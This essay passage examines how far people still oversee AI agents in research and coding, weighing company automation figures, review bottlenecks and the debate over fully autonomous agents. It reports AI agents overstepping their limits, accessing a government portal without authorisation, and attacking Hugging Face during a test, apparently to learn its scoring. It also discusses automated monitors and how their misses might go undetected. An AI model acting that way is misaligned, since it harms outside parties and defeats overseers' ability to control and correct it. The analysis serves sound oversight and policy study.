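| AL5 | AI finds the problem, solves it and deploys the solution with no human involvement | None |

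The share at AL4 was below 1% in February, so it has grown sharply. "Leads" is a misleading word for this level, because a person still supplies the task and supervises the work. The figure does not mean that Claude chose the direction of a quarter of Anthropic's research. Hasan and colleagues also use the label AL4, but for an agent that can reorganise the work itself, so a reader who knew one scale could easily misread the other.

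The figure also calls for caution because Anthropic produced it by examining its own work records, including Slack messages, and using its own models to rate them. Choices about what to count can change such figures considerably. For example, Anthropic reported that about 6% of its computing power for AI research went to safety work in one week of July. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the company called this figure conservative because it counted computing as capability work when the computing helped safety and capability equally.

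OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the company, people still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and they decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

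OpenAI also found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. The figure excludes tasks that failed or had uncertain outcomes, and OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success. It also doesn't distinguish interventions that answered a simple question from those that rescued the work. The finding is decent evidence that people still steer many long tasks, but agents also completed a good number of them without any help.

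Evidence that people set the priorities is weaker. OpenAI reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the tokens (small pieces of text) its agents write. But an agent could suggest a research direction in one sentence and then write code for it all week, and the suggestion would barely add to the token count. If researchers got used to accepting such suggestions, they would be setting priorities in name only. Lee and colleagues describe workplaces where AI already has what they call a "manager" role, in which workers are expected to follow its recommendations.

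All of these figures are self-reported, and OpenAI calls its own measurements preliminary. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Those companies have an incentive to report high automation to impress investors, but also to report high human involvement to reassure governments.

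Outside review has helped only partly. In May, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. Anthropic has since said it will embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

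For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw confidential evidence and could publish its main conclusions about risk. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a reasonable concern, and METR was free to disclose that there were redactions. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment on evidence they can't see, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's.

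### Twice the output, the same rate of mistakes

Programming has better public records than AI research, because software projects log each proposed change, who accepted it and whether anyone later removed it. In a July 2026 study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found that output per developer about doubled, while the share of proposed changes that were accepted (the merge rate) and the share of accepted changes that were later undone (the revert rate) stayed flat.

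The result counts against the fear that more output would quickly fill projects with obviously bad code. It is much less informative about review. Consider an invented team whose reviewers have 40 hours a month:

| Each month | Before | After output doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 100 | 200 |
| Changes merged, at 80% | 80 | 160 |
| Changes reverted, at 5% | 4 | 8 |
| Review time for each proposed change | 24 minutes | 12 minutes |

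Both rates are flat, but twice as many bad changes reach users, and reviewers give each change half as much attention. The rates could be flat because the reviewers have become more efficient, because the code has improved while they read it less carefully, or because they were approving nearly everything all along.

The revert rate also includes only faults that somebody noticed and fixed by undoing the change. Programmers often fix a fault with another change instead, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. Testing reviewers on old changes with known faults would reveal more about how well they catch faults, just as the benefits office could test its officers on old applications.

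Human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company describes this as an example of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process makes the next slowest part the limit. If a change takes four hours to write and one to review, and agents make the writing ten times faster, the total falls from 5 hours to 1.4. Review grows from a fifth of the total to more than two thirds. A manager who wants to save much more time can do so only by cutting review, so a company with fast agents has a stronger reason than before to let its reviewers skim.

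### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the more control people cede to an agent, the greater the risks to people. They rank agents by how much the AI model determines what the program does. At the lowest level, the model only processes text for a program that people wrote. At higher levels, it chooses which tools to use and whether to continue. They think nobody should build agents at the highest level, which are fully autonomous and write and run new code outside the limits people have set.

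One example is a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. An agent with full authority to respond might have skipped that comparison or done it badly, and nobody could have undone its response.

The opposing case is that autonomy should match risk. Under Zheng and colleagues' framework, an organisation can allow even A5, the highest level, if it is willing to accept accountability for what it delegates. They expect most real uses to stay between A1 and A3, and ask for much stronger justification above that. An agent that searches for better settings in a simulation, on a computer connected to nothing else, could reasonably run for a week without approval, and a ban that covered it would hold up work while protecting hardly anyone.

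The two positions are closer than they look, because an agent at A5 works within policies that people set beforehand. As long as those policies hold, it isn't fully autonomous in the sense Mitchell and colleagues object to. The two sides still disagree about whether people can judge the risk in advance and enforce the limits. Mitchell and colleagues have the stronger case when an agent can write and run any code, because what it can do then depends partly on what it finds while working. Matching autonomy to risk seems the better approach for an agent with a few fixed tools.

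Limits on a single agent can also shift risk to other agents. In August, OpenAI restricted Astra, then its most capable model in development, to more secure research environments because of evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Increases for other models offset about 85% of that reduction. This may have been safer, since those models were less capable, but a company that assesses each agent separately would not notice that total computing power had barely changed.

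### Who answers when an agent breaks in

OpenAI has given Australia's parliament an account of unauthorised access to a government portal by one of its agents. Having the company answer fits UNESCO's rule that responsibility should be traceable to a person or an existing legal entity. Questioning the agent would have made little sense, and an employee who started the task might have known nothing about the portal.

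The agent's access to the portal is a separate matter from the decision to run an agent that could reach it. People set the agent's task, decided what it could connect to, and decided how closely to watch it. An account of the access alone would explain how the agent got in, but not why anyone had put it in a position to do so. Parliament needs the second explanation more, because it concerns choices that OpenAI will make again.

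A hearing always comes after the event, so it can't limit the harm, and a company can answer fully to a parliament and still have told the officials who run a portal too late. For those officials, the important dates are when the developer noticed the access and when it told them, because until they are told they may not know to check their records.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and where Mitchell and her colleagues worked, shows how long the first step can take. OpenAI's agents attacked it between 11 and 13 July 2026 during a test of their cyber abilities, according to the company's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face found the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, so for about a week the people who should have answered for the attack didn't know they were responsible.

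METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, apparently in large part to learn how the test's scoring worked. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the agents were pursuing the test in ways its designers had not intended. This is the same problem as in the payslip case, with far worse consequences.

OpenAI had the authority to stop its agents and used it. On 20 July it temporarily shut down a service used for training and restored it with more restrictions. It later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The weak point was detection, because OpenAI could use this authority only once it knew that something was wrong.

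### Which reading current practice meets

If OpenAI's account is right, the decision reading holds only near the top of these organisations. People choose the research priorities and decide which systems to deploy, but agents take most of the actions in between without approval. Whether that satisfies the reading depends on which actions are consequential. Connecting to somebody else's computer is consequential, and nobody approved it when it happened in July.

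The supervision reading is harder to judge, because machines now do much of the supervising. Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in all. Checking a billion decisions in a month at one a second would have taken more than 1,600 people working eight-hour days. A second system looked for problems afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those went on to a person.

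A monitor that can block an action before it happens is probably a better safeguard than a tired employee. But the low rate of blocking could mean either that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed harmful actions, and people see too few transcripts to tell which on their own. Somebody needs to test the monitor by giving it harmful actions in a safe environment. People can then supervise 30,000 agents by supervising the monitor, without exceeding the number of systems one person can check.

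By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. On average, each researcher had to account for about 25 hours of agent work in an eight-hour day. She couldn't have followed all of it, so her responsibility for it rests mainly on the instructions she gave and the tests she ran.

Current practice therefore comes closest to the answerability reading. The companies publish figures, explain incidents and accept that the agents are theirs, though they often do so late and rely largely on their own evidence.

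Setting the goal makes a person responsible only if they know enough to have set it differently. In the payslip example, the head of the office must know what the agent can reach, including whether it actually works on a copy and whether it can contact anything outside the office. She should know whether the agent would report failure or look for a way round its limits if it couldn't complete a task within them. She must also know what her acceptance test would miss and how soon she would hear about a problem. As with tracing, she must understand that she will have to answer for the result.

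She doesn't need to read the code to know these things, but she depends on other people to tell her. If the supplier assured her that the agent worked on a copy, but it altered the live records, she would still owe applicants an explanation and a correction, and the supplier should answer for the agent's access to those records.
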